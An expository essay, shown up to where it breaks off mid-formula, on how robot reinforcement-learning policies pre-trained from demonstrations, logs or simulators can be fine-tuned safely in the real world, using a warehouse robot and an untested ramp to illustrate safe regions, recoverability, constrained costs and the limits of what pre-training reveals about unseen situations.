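# Fine-tuning pre-trained policies in the real world: what is uncertain outside the known safe region

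## Background: pre-training, online fine-tuning and safety limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Trial and error on real machines is slow and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often divide the learning into two stages. The agent first learns from recordings or in a simulator, where its mistakes do no harm. It then continues to learn from its own experience in the real environment, which is called online fine-tuning. To improve, it must sometimes do things that the first stage did not cover. Some of these lie outside the known safe region, which is the set of situations and actions for which there is evidence beforehand that a safety limit will hold.

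Suppose a warehouse robot carries bins from the shelves to a packing station. It was pre-trained on logs from older robots, which all drove along dry, level aisles. It does the job tolerably on its first day, and its owner wants it to get faster.

### States, actions, rewards and critics

At any moment the robot is in a state s, which includes its position, its speed and what its cameras show. It takes an action a, such as a wheel speed and a steering angle. A new state follows, and with it a reward r, a number that the designers define so that more of it means better work. For the warehouse, let the reward be −1 for every second that a bin is under way. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state, and nowadays it is usually a neural network. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from recorded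 data, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the highest

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor, typically slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

The value of a state s is the total reward the robot can expect from s onwards if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. A critic is a network that estimates Q(s, a).

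One could train a critic by waiting until each delivery is over, adding up the rewards and correcting the estimate. Most current methods do not wait. They use the fact that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy takes there. Training moves the critic's output for (s, a) towards r plus γ times the critic's own output one step later. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* calls this bootstrapping: updating an estimate partly from other learned estimates, before the final outcome is in. Suppose the critic puts the entrance of an aisle at −40, and the robot gets there from the loading dock in 5 seconds. Leaving the discount aside, the training target for the dock is −45. If the −40 is right, the robot has learned something about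 the dock after five seconds of driving. If it is wrong, the error has just spread to the dock.

Many methods for robots alternate between fitting the critic to past experience and shifting the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. The experience is stored as entries (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, from which the learner draws its training examples.

### Where a pre-trained policy comes from

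Demonstrations are one of the three usual sources of pre-trained policies. People steer the robot, and a network learns to reproduce their action in each state. Vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, mostly start out this way. A known weakness of imitation is that a single mistake can carry the robot into states that no demonstrator visited, where it may keep making mistakes. Levine and colleagues cite a proof that the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes therefore grows as H²ε, where H is the number of steps in the job and ε is the network's probability of error per step on states like those in its training data. If people also label the right action in the states that the robot itself reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For a job of 100 steps with ε = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, this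 lowers the bound from 10 mistakes to 0.1.

*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes a mild case of this on a home-built robot arm. The policy for putting a cube in a tray succeeded on the first try when run on its own, but failed all five times when run in a loop. It failed because each attempt started wherever the last one had ended, while every demonstration had started from the same resting pose. Returning the arm to that pose between attempts fixed the problem.

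The second source is logged data, which include rewards as well as actions and need not come from experts. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on this fixed record with no further interaction. The policy can in principle outperform the behaviour in the log, but this requires answering what Levine and colleagues call "what if" questions, about courses of action that the log does not contain.

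The third source is a simulator, in which the agent can practise by ordinary trial and error. Its drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real machine respond to the same action. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot and a simulation of it, trained 2,304 walking policies in the simulation, and tried ten of them on the real robot. All ten walked in roughly the right direction, but the best policy in simulation came sixth in reality, so the simulator's ranking was a poor guide to which policy to deploy.

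### Why offline methods mark down the unfamiliar

The warehouse has a ramp near the packing station, a shortcut that no logged robot ever took. At the junction in front of it, every robot took the aisle, which takes 60 seconds, so the critic learns a value of −60 for the aisle. The log has no data on the ramp's value, but the network still produces one as a by-product of fitting everything else. If that value happens to be −90, the policy avoids the ramp and little harm follows. If it happens to be −20, the policy update selects the ramp, and the target for a state 5 seconds before the junction becomes −25, although the log supports only −65. Choosing the highest value favors overestimates, and bootstrapping then passes them back to earlier states. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the outcome as "gross value overestimation".

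An agent that learns online has a remedy, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out: it tries the action and observes what it is really worth. Offline there is no such trial. Some methods therefore hold the policy close to the logged behaviour. Kumar and colleagues instead change what the critic minimises, which becomes

α · (average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the logged actions) + ½ · (bootstrapping error)²

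The first term lowers the values of actions the policy tends to choose and raises the values of actions in the log, so an action's value is lowered most when the policy chooses it much more often than it appears in the log. The second term fits the critic to the data in the usual way. With a large enough α, the critic's average value for the policy is provably very likely to be no higher than the true one. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the logged behaviour had some chance of choosing every action, which is not true of the ramp. In the paper's experiments, the method often reached two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. The general idea, pessimism about what the data lack, has become standard.

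Such a penalty lowers the ramp's value because the ramp is missing from the log, so a ramp with a new rubber surface would incur the same penalty as one covered in oil.

### Fine-tuning and learning from scratch

Online fine-tuning trains a pre-trained policy further on experience it gathers in the target environment. *RoboFFT* (2026) describes a procedure for real robots that starts with imitation of human demonstrations, then applies offline reinforcement learning to runs produced by the imitation policy, and finally moves to online learning, keeping both the policy and the critic. Other work omits the offline reinforcement learning. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) examines online learning that starts from a policy trained only with supervised learning. The difference matters for safety because a robot with a pre-trained critic begins online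 learning with estimates of how good actions are, which may be wrong, while a robot without one has to learn these estimates as it operates.

Good offline results do not guarantee that a policy will perform well at the start of online fine-tuning. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an offline policy can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment, and that testing it uses some of the limited real trials that fine-tuning also needs. Performance may also drop when fine-tuning begins.

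The alternative is learning from scratch, which means training online from random parameters with no prior data. This can work on real hardware. The Open Ant robot learned to walk in about an hour with each of two quite different algorithms. One of them, Soft Actor-Critic, began with about 2,000 steps of random actions, which took about four minutes. Lupu and colleagues had reduced this from the usual 5,000 steps, partly because random actions could damage the robot. They had also used the simulation to choose or check the settings of both algorithms, so although the policies were learned from scratch, the project as a whole relied partly on earlier work in simulation.

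### Costs, budgets and the time at which they apply

So far nothing in the warehouse robot's objective mentions collisions. The simplest repair is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons against relying on this. Nobody can work out beforehand which penalty yields a required level of safety: too small a penalty teaches unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may leave the agent learning nothing at all. And a fixed penalty, even one that makes the finished policy safe, does not account for a requirement to stay safe during training. They propose to keep safety separate. A cost c is a number charged for harmful events, and the safety budget d is the most of it that a policy may incur:

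maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected reward as before, and J_c is the expected cost, computed the same way with c in place of r. Researchers call this setup a constrained Markov decision process.

A limit on expected cost still allows rare shifts with many collisions. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the budget d is 0.1 per shift, a policy that has no collisions in 99 of every 100 shifts and ten in the other meets the budget exactly. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a version that requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability at least η. The same policy meets this requirement at η = 0.99 but not at 0.999. The strictest versions in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) require the limit to hold at every step with probability one, which usually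 reduces reward.

Safety limits also differ in whether they apply throughout training or only to the final policy. If two robots learn the same collision-free policy, but one had 300 collisions while learning it, a test of the finished policies cannot tell them apart. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average cost over the whole of training alongside the cost of the final policy. They acknowledge that writing down the constraint does not ensure a low cost during training, because the formula specifies which policies are acceptable but not how to learn one without breaking the limit. Wachi and colleagues sort existing algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training or only after convergence. Algorithms that guarantee it during training mostly use limits that hold at each step. In their table, Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee of either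 kind for several of the best-known deep-learning methods that work with an expected cost.

Offline training causes no safety violations because the agent never acts in the environment. This is an advantage over training from scratch, but it applies only to the first stage. Once fine-tuning starts in the real world, any unsafe action the agent takes is a safety violation.

### What changes outside the simulator

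*Robotic World Model* (2025) trained policies for legged robots and robot arms using a learned model of the robot's motion. In the online phase, the policy often exploited small errors in that model and became overconfident, which led to more than 20 collisions on average. Because this phase ran in simulation, the collisions served as useful corrections. They would have been unacceptable on hardware, which is one reason the paper did not attempt the online phase there.

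The second difference is that a simulator can reset the scene automatically after each failed attempt, whereas in a real workshop a person has to do it. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of less frequent resets on pre-trained vision-language-action models that they fine-tuned on simulated pick-and-place tasks. The model OpenVLA reached 65% success with a reset before every task, 37% with one every four tasks, and zero with one every 32. Objects drifted around the table and eventually out of the arm's reach, after which no action could earn a reward and the model had nothing to learn from. A scripted check that reset the scene whenever this happened raised another model, SpatialVLA, from 14% to 64% success. The loss was therefore largely avoidable, but on a real robot a person would have to do these resets.

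Real-world trials are also few, and each one takes time and risks damaging the robot. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) reports that most algorithms need millions of interactions, which wear out hardware, and that unsafe actions during learning can do irreversible damage. The Open Ant used far fewer, around 30,000 steps in an hour of learning with Soft Actor-Critic, but it weighs 1.2 kilograms and its designers built it to survive random movement. They repaired a broken leg in ten minutes. Even a competent policy can waste much of its time on failed attempts. In 51 minutes of operation on their arm, Telrandhe and Sharma found that failures took up 27% of the execution time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another. The samples were small and the policies were no longer learning. A policy that is still exploring would presumably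 waste more time.

### The ramp

The ramp might cut the warehouse robot's trip from 60 seconds to 20. It might also be too steep for a full load, or slippery when the loading doors are open in the rain, and a robot that tips over there may injure someone. The robot's log contains thousands of turns, stops and near misses, all on a dry, level floor. The critic gives the ramp a low value only because the log doesn't include it. An untrained robot has no log and no such value, and would first reach the ramp, if at all, after a long period of trial and error in the aisles. Once both robots reach the ramp, can the pre-trained one predict what will happen next any better than the untrained one?

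## What counts as a known safe region

Whether the ramp lies outside the known safe region depends on what counts as evidence of safety. An engineer could cite the robot's log, a proof, the output of a trained network or a record of safe runs in a simulator. Each defines a different region, so the ramp might be inside one and outside another.

### Covered by data

In the loosest sense, a situation is known if the log contains many entries like it. This is called coverage, and pessimistic offline training keeps a policy close to the situations the log covers. But coverage only measures how often something happened. To judge whether it went well, we need a log that also records how bad the outcomes were.

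Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, work out how much one can learn from recorded costs. A baseline policy already works safely in the real environment, and its owners want to replace it with a candidate trained in simulation. Before the candidate acts at all, the method estimates its cost from the baseline's runs, counting each recorded action more heavily the likelier the candidate is to take it. The weight of an action is

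ρ(s, a) = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The weights multiply along a run. The candidate passes if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost lies within the limit.

If the baseline takes the ramp on one trip in 100 and the candidate always takes it, each recorded ramp trip counts 100 times. If the baseline never takes the ramp, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and more logging doesn't help. Moderate differences also multiply over a run. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take the recorded action at each of ten decisions, the run gets a weight of 1,024, so a handful of runs can dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess assume a known ceiling on the weights and cut off whatever exceeds it. Where that assumption fails, the estimated cost is too low, and an unsafe policy can look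 safe. They also need the first policy to be safe by construction or shown to be safe by a test on its own real runs.

### Certified under every model that fits the data

A stricter meaning requires a proof. An action counts as safe only if it stays within the limit in every model of the environment that fits both the data and some stated assumptions. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) takes this approach, assigning to each state and action the set of all outcomes that current knowledge allows.

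Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, get further by assuming that safety changes gradually. Each state s has a safety value g(s), unknown until the agent measures it, which must stay above a threshold h. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance d, then a measured state s′ certifies its neighbour s whenever

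l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is the lower end of the confidence interval for g at s′. Suppose g is the grip of the floor, the robot needs at least 0.4, and grip changes by at most 0.05 per metre. If the robot has measured at least 0.6 at some spot, everything within 4 metres of that spot is certified safe. An algorithm can enlarge the certified set step by step in this way and, with high probability, never break the limit.

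The designers assumed the figure of 0.05, though, and an oil patch with a sharp edge makes both that figure and the certificate for the surrounding floor false. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable because, as Turchetta and colleagues point out, nobody can keep every visited state safe without any prior knowledge of how safety varies.

### Scored as safe by a learned critic

A safety critic estimates the future cost or probability of failure that follows an action. The safe region is then every state and action whose estimate is below some threshold, such as a 1% probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes robots that pursue their task inside such a region and switch to a recovery manoeuvre at its boundary. A region learned from past failures can be much larger than one built only from past successes, which gives the robot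 more room to explore.

The drawback is that the network, like the ordinary critic, also produces a number for the ramp. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that learned safety checks "may fail silently and unpredictably" on data sufficiently unlike their training data. A low risk estimate can mean either that similar actions turned out well or that the training data contained nothing similar.

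### Safe in simulation

A policy that stays within its safety budget for millions of simulated steps may still exceed it on a real machine. To reduce this risk, engineers often use domain randomisation, varying the simulator's friction, masses and other settings during training in the hope that the real machine will resemble one of the variants. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies trained this way on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The policies stayed within the safety budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines.

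Part of the trouble is averaging. Suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions per shift and the warehouse robot trains on ten simulated floors. It has no collisions on nine of them and one per shift on the tenth, which is wet. The average is 0.1, so the policy passes. If the real floor is like the tenth, the robot exceeds its budget tenfold. The other part is that no variant may match the real machine. As and colleagues prove that

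real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the next states that the simulator and the real machine produce, and L limits how fast expected future cost changes between nearby states. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors can matter a great deal. Measuring the mismatch requires real data, so SPiDR uses disagreement among the simulator's variants as a proxy and adds a cost wherever they disagree. The resulting policies stayed within the limit on both machines, but such a policy may also avoid places that are safe.

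Safety in simulation does sometimes carry over to the real world with little loss. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials with a wheeled robot in a laboratory laid out like its simulator. The safety rate was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% in reality, while task success fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. On the Go1, policies trained with and without SPiDR's extra cost lost about the same amount of reward on the real robot, but only those trained with the extra cost stayed within the limit. Task performance after transfer is therefore a poor guide to safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a robot that still places objects accurately but exceeds its force limits.

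| Meaning | Evidence it needs | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by data | Many logged entries near the state and action, with their costs | Dangerous behaviour was common in the log and ended well by luck |
| Certified under every model that fits | Data, a safe starting set, and assumptions about how conditions vary | An assumption is false, or the environment has changed since |
| Scored as safe by a critic | A network whose training data resemble the situation and include failures | The score is low only because the network has seen nothing similar |
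| Safe in simulation | Simulated runs within the budget, and some limit on the simulator's error | The real machine responds differently to the same action |

### A way back

A state counts as known to be safe only if there is evidence that harm can still be avoided from there on, not just that the state is harmless now. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second down a narrow dead-end aisle and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it is still at full speed 1.5 metres from the end, it has touched nothing and its cost so far is zero, but it will hit the wall whatever it does. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of a car that follows another too fast. No collision happens at the next step, but the car eventually reaches a state in which no action can prevent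 one.

A state can also be unsafe because the agent can't leave it, even if it never leads to a crash. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) simulated a rover on a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, using measured terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon drove it into a crater, where it was undamaged but stuck. The algorithm relied on ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually undo every mistake, which doesn't hold for most physical systems.

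Moldovan and Abbeel instead require that the agent can get home. An exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

P(the agent reaches home by following π_r from S_T) ≥ δ

S_T is the state in which someone recalls the agent at a random time T. The probability covers both chance in the environment and uncertainty about what the environment is like. In the Mars simulation, this requirement helped exploration. Over 15,000 steps, the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much as the ordinary explorer with δ = 0.98, and about eleven times as much with δ = 0.70. With δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible because some uncertainty about the terrain always remained.

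On Moldovan and Abbeel's view, a state is safe only if the agent knows a way back from it. This requires a single return policy that works across all the environments the agent considers possible, which they explain with an example similar to this one. Suppose the ramp leads to a yard with two gates. One leads back to the aisles and the other drops the robot off a kerb it cannot climb, and nobody knows which is which. A way back exists, but the robot will find it only half the time, so the yard is not safe.

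Turchetta and colleagues add the same requirement to their certificate. The agent may visit a state only if the state meets the safety limit, the agent can get there safely, and it can return through states that also meet the limit. They assume that each move has a single known outcome, which is not true on sand or ice. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the conditions to moves with random outcomes, so that a skid must not carry the robot somewhere it cannot safely leave. The method still requires known probabilities for the outcomes, a safety function that changes gradually, and a starting set in which the agent can always find a safe action.

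Some robots use a more practical version of this test, keeping a set of states from which they have already completed the task. In Thananjeyan's methods, the robot may leave this set to explore as long as it can, at least approximately, return to it, and new successes enlarge the set. *LS3* (2021) does this for robots that learn from camera images. The test excludes harmless dead ends, such as a corner where the robot is undamaged but stuck, because the robot has never completed the task from there. Thananjeyan proves guarantees for robots whose dynamics are known. When the robot has to learn its dynamics, those guarantees no longer hold, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

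### Actions and policies as well as places

The known safe region can't be drawn on the warehouse floor plan alone, because safety also depends on the robot's speed, its next action and the policy that controls it afterwards. The same square metre may be safe at walking pace and unsafe at full speed. At the top of the ramp, stopping may be safe and accelerating unsafe. If the robot is 3 metres from the end of the dead-end aisle, again moving at 2 metres per second, full braking stops it in 2 metres, so at least one policy is safe from there. A policy that never brakes at more than half strength needs 4 metres and hits the wall.

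*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang et al., 2023) distinguishes the largest possible region, from which some policy can stay within the limit forever, from the region of a particular policy. The second region lies inside the first, and the paper calls it the policy's "safe working area".

Moldovan and Abbeel go further and argue that even a list of safe states and actions is not enough to define safety. In their counterexample, a safe policy and an unsafe one begin with the same action and pass through the same state. The unsafe one then repeats another action until it reaches a state it cannot leave. Safety also depends on how often a robot visits a place. If each pass of a blind corner carries a 0.1% risk of an accident, a robot that passes it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one accident.

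A usable definition of safety therefore resembles a Q-value. Action a in state s is safe for policy π if an agent that takes a and then follows π stays within the limit with a stated probability over a stated period. This complicates fine-tuning because every update changes both π and the safe region.

One way to define the region is by a fixed fallback policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines the fallback policy's recoverable set as the states from which that policy stays within the limits and reaches a known safe set by a deadline. If the model used to compute the recoverable set is accurate, the robot stays safe however poor the learning policy is, as long as each action leaves the robot inside that set.

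The region is then limited by how well the one fallback works. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) note that a fallback can become unsuitable when conditions change, even though another would still work. Their robots predict the results of several fallbacks at every moment and rely on one whose predicted result is safe. The predictions cover only a limited time, so they do not by themselves establish that the robot will stay safe afterwards.

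### Three hard cases

Suppose part of the log comes from a forklift whose human driver liked to overtake just before a blind corner. The log contains 300 such manoeuvres and no crash. Because the log covers the manoeuvre so well, pessimistic offline training would not penalise it. A safety critic trained on this log would probably score it as safe too, because none of the examples ends in a crash. Yet if each attempt had a 1% chance of a crash, a driver would still complete 300 without one about 5% of the time, so the log hardly rules out that rate. At that rate, a robot that learned the habit would crash about ten times in 1,000 attempts. An upper confidence bound, of the kind that Tangri and Calliess compare with the limit, works better here. If the limit is 0.1% per attempt, 300 attempts without a crash are too few to bring the bound below it.

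A wide, dry corridor that no vehicle has ever entered may be safe without anyone knowing it. Whether a certificate covers it depends on how close the nearest measurements are and on how fast the designers assume conditions can change. A safety critic might score it correctly if it looks like the aisles in the log. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid experiments, the agent at first ruled out a safe move because it could find no way back, then allowed it after observing more of the map. Leaving the corridor out of the known safe region slows the robot down, whereas wrongly including the blind corner could injure someone.

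In the last case, someone spills oil in an aisle that the robots have used thousands of times. If the cameras miss the oil, the state looks the same as before, but braking deceleration falls from 1 to 0.25 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance at 2 metres per second grows from 2 metres to 8. All four kinds of evidence can fail together. The log covers the aisle well, the certificate uses measurements from before the spill, the critic learned from the dry floor, and the simulator contains no oil.

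In Turchetta and colleagues' method, the certified set never shrinks as measurements come in. That is sensible in a fixed environment but wrong here, because the oil changed the aisle. Kim and colleagues allow new observations to remove states as well as add them, and tested their method in simulated highway driving with abrupt changes in friction. Their analysis still depends on the robot perceiving the current limits correctly. If the robot's sensors had registered the oil, the oil would have been part of the state, and the aisle would have counted as a new, uncovered situation.

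### Bounded exploration

In their 2016 list of research directions, Amodei and colleagues included bounded exploration. The agent may explore freely within a part of the state space that is known to be safe, if it can recover from even the worst action there or the harm is limited. Their example is a quadcopter far enough from the ground that a human or another policy has time to rescue it. With a model of the environment, the agent can also predict whether an action would take it outside the region.

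The condition covers the worst action, so it holds whatever the policy does. A random policy is therefore as acceptable inside the region as a pre-trained one. Pre-training may still save time there, but the safety case does not depend on it.

The proposal also requires somebody to know the region before exploration starts, and Amodei and colleagues offer no general way to find it. The rescuer has to be fast enough, because a quadcopter that loses all lift at 45 metres hits the ground after about three seconds, and at 5 metres after about one. The model that predicts when the agent will leave the region has to be accurate at the boundary, where data are likely to be sparse.

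Amodei and colleagues also list a less demanding variant, in which the agent may take any action from which a trusted policy can recover. A quadcopter may dive towards the ground, for example, as long as the trusted policy can pull it out in time. The agent must therefore stay inside the trusted policy's recoverable set.

Later methods make comparable assumptions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) groups safe exploration methods by what they assume. Some assume that the agent knows the exact safety constraint from the start. Others learn the constraint but give the agent a safe fallback. To avoid all violations, they generally also assume that the violation at any one step is bounded and that the fallback stays within the limit by a known margin.

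The worst action on the ramp would tip the robot over next to people, so bounded exploration would not let it use the ramp. The warehouse operator could change this by closing the ramp to staff and padding the floor around it, which would limit the harm from a fall. Otherwise the robot has to stay in the aisles and cannot test whether the ramp would save 40 seconds a trip.

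## What the policy does not know outside the region

If the operator closes the ramp to staff and lets the robot try it, the environment's response, the reward, the cost, and the output of the robot's own network are all still unknown when the robot gets there.

The response includes whether the wheels grip in the rain and how far a loaded robot rolls back if it stops halfway up. In the warehouse, the response determines the reward, because the designers set the reward to −1 per second. In other tasks, an agent can know exactly where each action leads and still not know what reward it will get there. *Hybrid RL* (2022) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in A and moves to B or C. Every action in B gives a reward of 1. In C, only one of two actions gives a reward of 1, and which one depends on the environment. An agent whose data cover only A and B knows how to reach C but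 not which action to take there.

The cost is a separate unknown, because a log of delivery times may leave out every bump and near miss.

Training determines the network's output only for the aisles, so engineers don't know in advance what it will return for the ramp. They can find out without risk by photographing the ramp, feeding the pictures to the network, and reading the critic's value and the policy's action. They then know what the robot would try to do on the ramp, but not what would happen if it tried.

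### Ignorance and chance

An outcome can be hard to predict because the robot lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty). *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) distinguishes the two by the effect of unlimited data, which would eliminate epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) add in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that the data have to be the right kind. Another million trips through the aisles would not be the right data for learning about the ramp.

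A 50% chance of tipping over can mean either. Perhaps the ramp tips the robot every time or never, and nobody knows which. One attempt then settles the matter. Or perhaps everyone knows that gusts of wind tip the robot on half of all attempts, and a thousand attempts leave the next one at 50%. Römer and colleagues use the standard formula for telling these apart:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

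The models are different versions of the environment that fit the data. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin flip. In the "every time or never" case, each model predicts either 0% or 100%, so the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In the windy case, every model predicts 50%, so the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0.

### Two warehouses with the same aisles

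Suppose a robot is in one of two warehouses, W₁ or W₂, but which one is unknown. In the aisles, every action has the same consequences with the same probabilities in both warehouses. The ramp is a harmless shortcut in W₁, but it tips the robot over in W₂. All the robot's data, D, come from the aisles.

The probability of a log is a product over its steps. Each step contributes the probability that the logged policy chose the action and the probability that the environment responded as it did. The policy is the same in both warehouses and so are the aisles, which means that P(D | W₁) = P(D | W₂). Bayes' rule then gives

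P(W₁ | D) / P(W₂ | D) = [P(D | W₁) / P(D | W₂)] · [P(W₁) / P(W₂)] = P(W₁) / P(W₂)

If W₁ was nine times as likely as W₂ before the first trip, it is still nine times as likely after a million trips inside the region. A robot pre-trained only on data from inside the region is therefore no better able to tell which warehouse it is in than an untrained robot that starts with the same odds.

Versions of this argument are common in the theory of learning from logged data. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bases a proof on two environments in which the logged policy produces identical data. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) calls a state and action "identifying" if two environments differ there. Without an identifying state and action in the data, it is impossible to tell which environment the data came from. In the ramp example, the identifying action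 is driving up the ramp. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) concludes that if the log never covers a state, it does not determine the value of any policy that might go there.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the starkest form of this problem, which it calls "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Any untried action could be either one, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. Researchers can assume that every mistake can be undone, give the agent a safe fallback beforehand, or, as Plaut and colleagues do, let it ask for help. In the warehouse, help from a driver who has taken the ramp before would resolve the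 uncertainty, because that driver has data from outside the region.

### What could link the aisles to the ramp

The argument is valid, but it compares only warehouses that have the same aisles. Before any data arrive the aisles are uncertain too, and they may have something in common with the ramp. Suppose the probabilities beforehand are these:

| | Ramp grips | Ramp is slippery |
|---|---|---|
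| Aisles grip | 40% | 10% |
| Aisles are slippery | 10% | 40% |

An untrained robot puts the chance of a slippery ramp at 50%. The log shows that the aisles grip, which rules out the bottom row and leaves a 10-in-50 chance, or 20%, that the ramp is slippery. The odds within the top row are four to one both before and after the log is taken into account, as the argument requires, but the pre-trained robot now has more information about the ramp than the untrained one. If all four entries had been 25%, the chance of a slippery ramp would have stayed at 50%. Whether pre-training helps outside the region therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that conditions inside and outside it are correlated.

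**Smoothness.** One possible reason is that conditions change gradually, as Turchetta and colleagues' certificates assume. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes a similar assumption about advice, that an action a supervisor recommends in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Applying either assumption to the ramp would require showing that risk changes gradually between a level floor and this slope, and that the ramp is close enough to the aisles for experience there to be relevant. Tipping over happens abruptly. A robot whose centre of mass is 1 metre up and 0.3 metres behind its front wheels can stand facing down a slope of 16 degrees, but falls at 17. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) assumes smoothness in its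 proofs and acknowledges that contact between a real robot and its surroundings can violate that assumption.

Gravity and the robot's own weight are the same everywhere, so some evidence from the aisles applies to the ramp. Braking pitches a load forward just as a downhill slope does, so a robot that has braked at 1 metre per second squared on level ground without tipping could also stand facing down a slope of nearly 6 degrees with the same load. But driving in the aisles doesn't show how well the robot would grip a wet ramp, because the amount of friction depends on the surface even though the laws of friction are the same. Pre-training in a simulator has the same limitation. To rely on it for the ramp, somebody would have to show that the randomised conditions include this slope and this surface in the rain.

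**Broad prior experience.** A model trained on data from many robots may have met other ramps. The two-warehouse argument then no longer applies unchanged, because the data are not all from aisles. One would still have to show that those ramps resembled this one in slope, surface and load, and that the data include robots that fell. Broad training data alone do not guarantee that a model will work in a new setting. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried the vision-language-action model π0 on their laboratory arm. Its developers had trained it on a large collection of robot data, but it did not succeed once in preliminary tests, and the *SAFECAST* team had to train it further on 20 demonstrations. A related model, π0-FAST, managed some of the tasks without further training.

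### False confidence

An untrained critic's values for the ramp and the aisles all depend on its random starting parameters, so nobody would rely on any of them. A pre-trained critic's values for the aisles have been accurate thousands of times, but its value for the ramp comes in the same form, with nothing to mark it as unsupported.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system in which a language model planned a robot's tasks and sometimes proposed impossible ones, such as picking up the table. The critics had not been trained on such proposals and gave some of them wrongly high values, and the planner selected them.

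A policy can also be confidently wrong in states close to its training data. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) improve a pre-trained policy by learning corrections to its actions. At first they apply corrections only where the policy is uncertain, assuming that it is right wherever it is certain. When they measured uncertainty as the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the training data, the method failed to improve on the original policy on two of three datasets for a simulated kitchen task. Those two datasets contained random play, so a state could be close to the data even if nobody had done anything useful there. Measuring disagreement among several policies worked better.

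### Measuring uncertainty

Where the quantities are few and well behaved, engineers can use a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that starts from an assumption about how strongly the values at any two points correlate, usually less the further apart they are. From a set of measurements it computes an estimate and a margin of error for every other point. After one exact measurement, the variance at another point is

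σ²(1 − k²)

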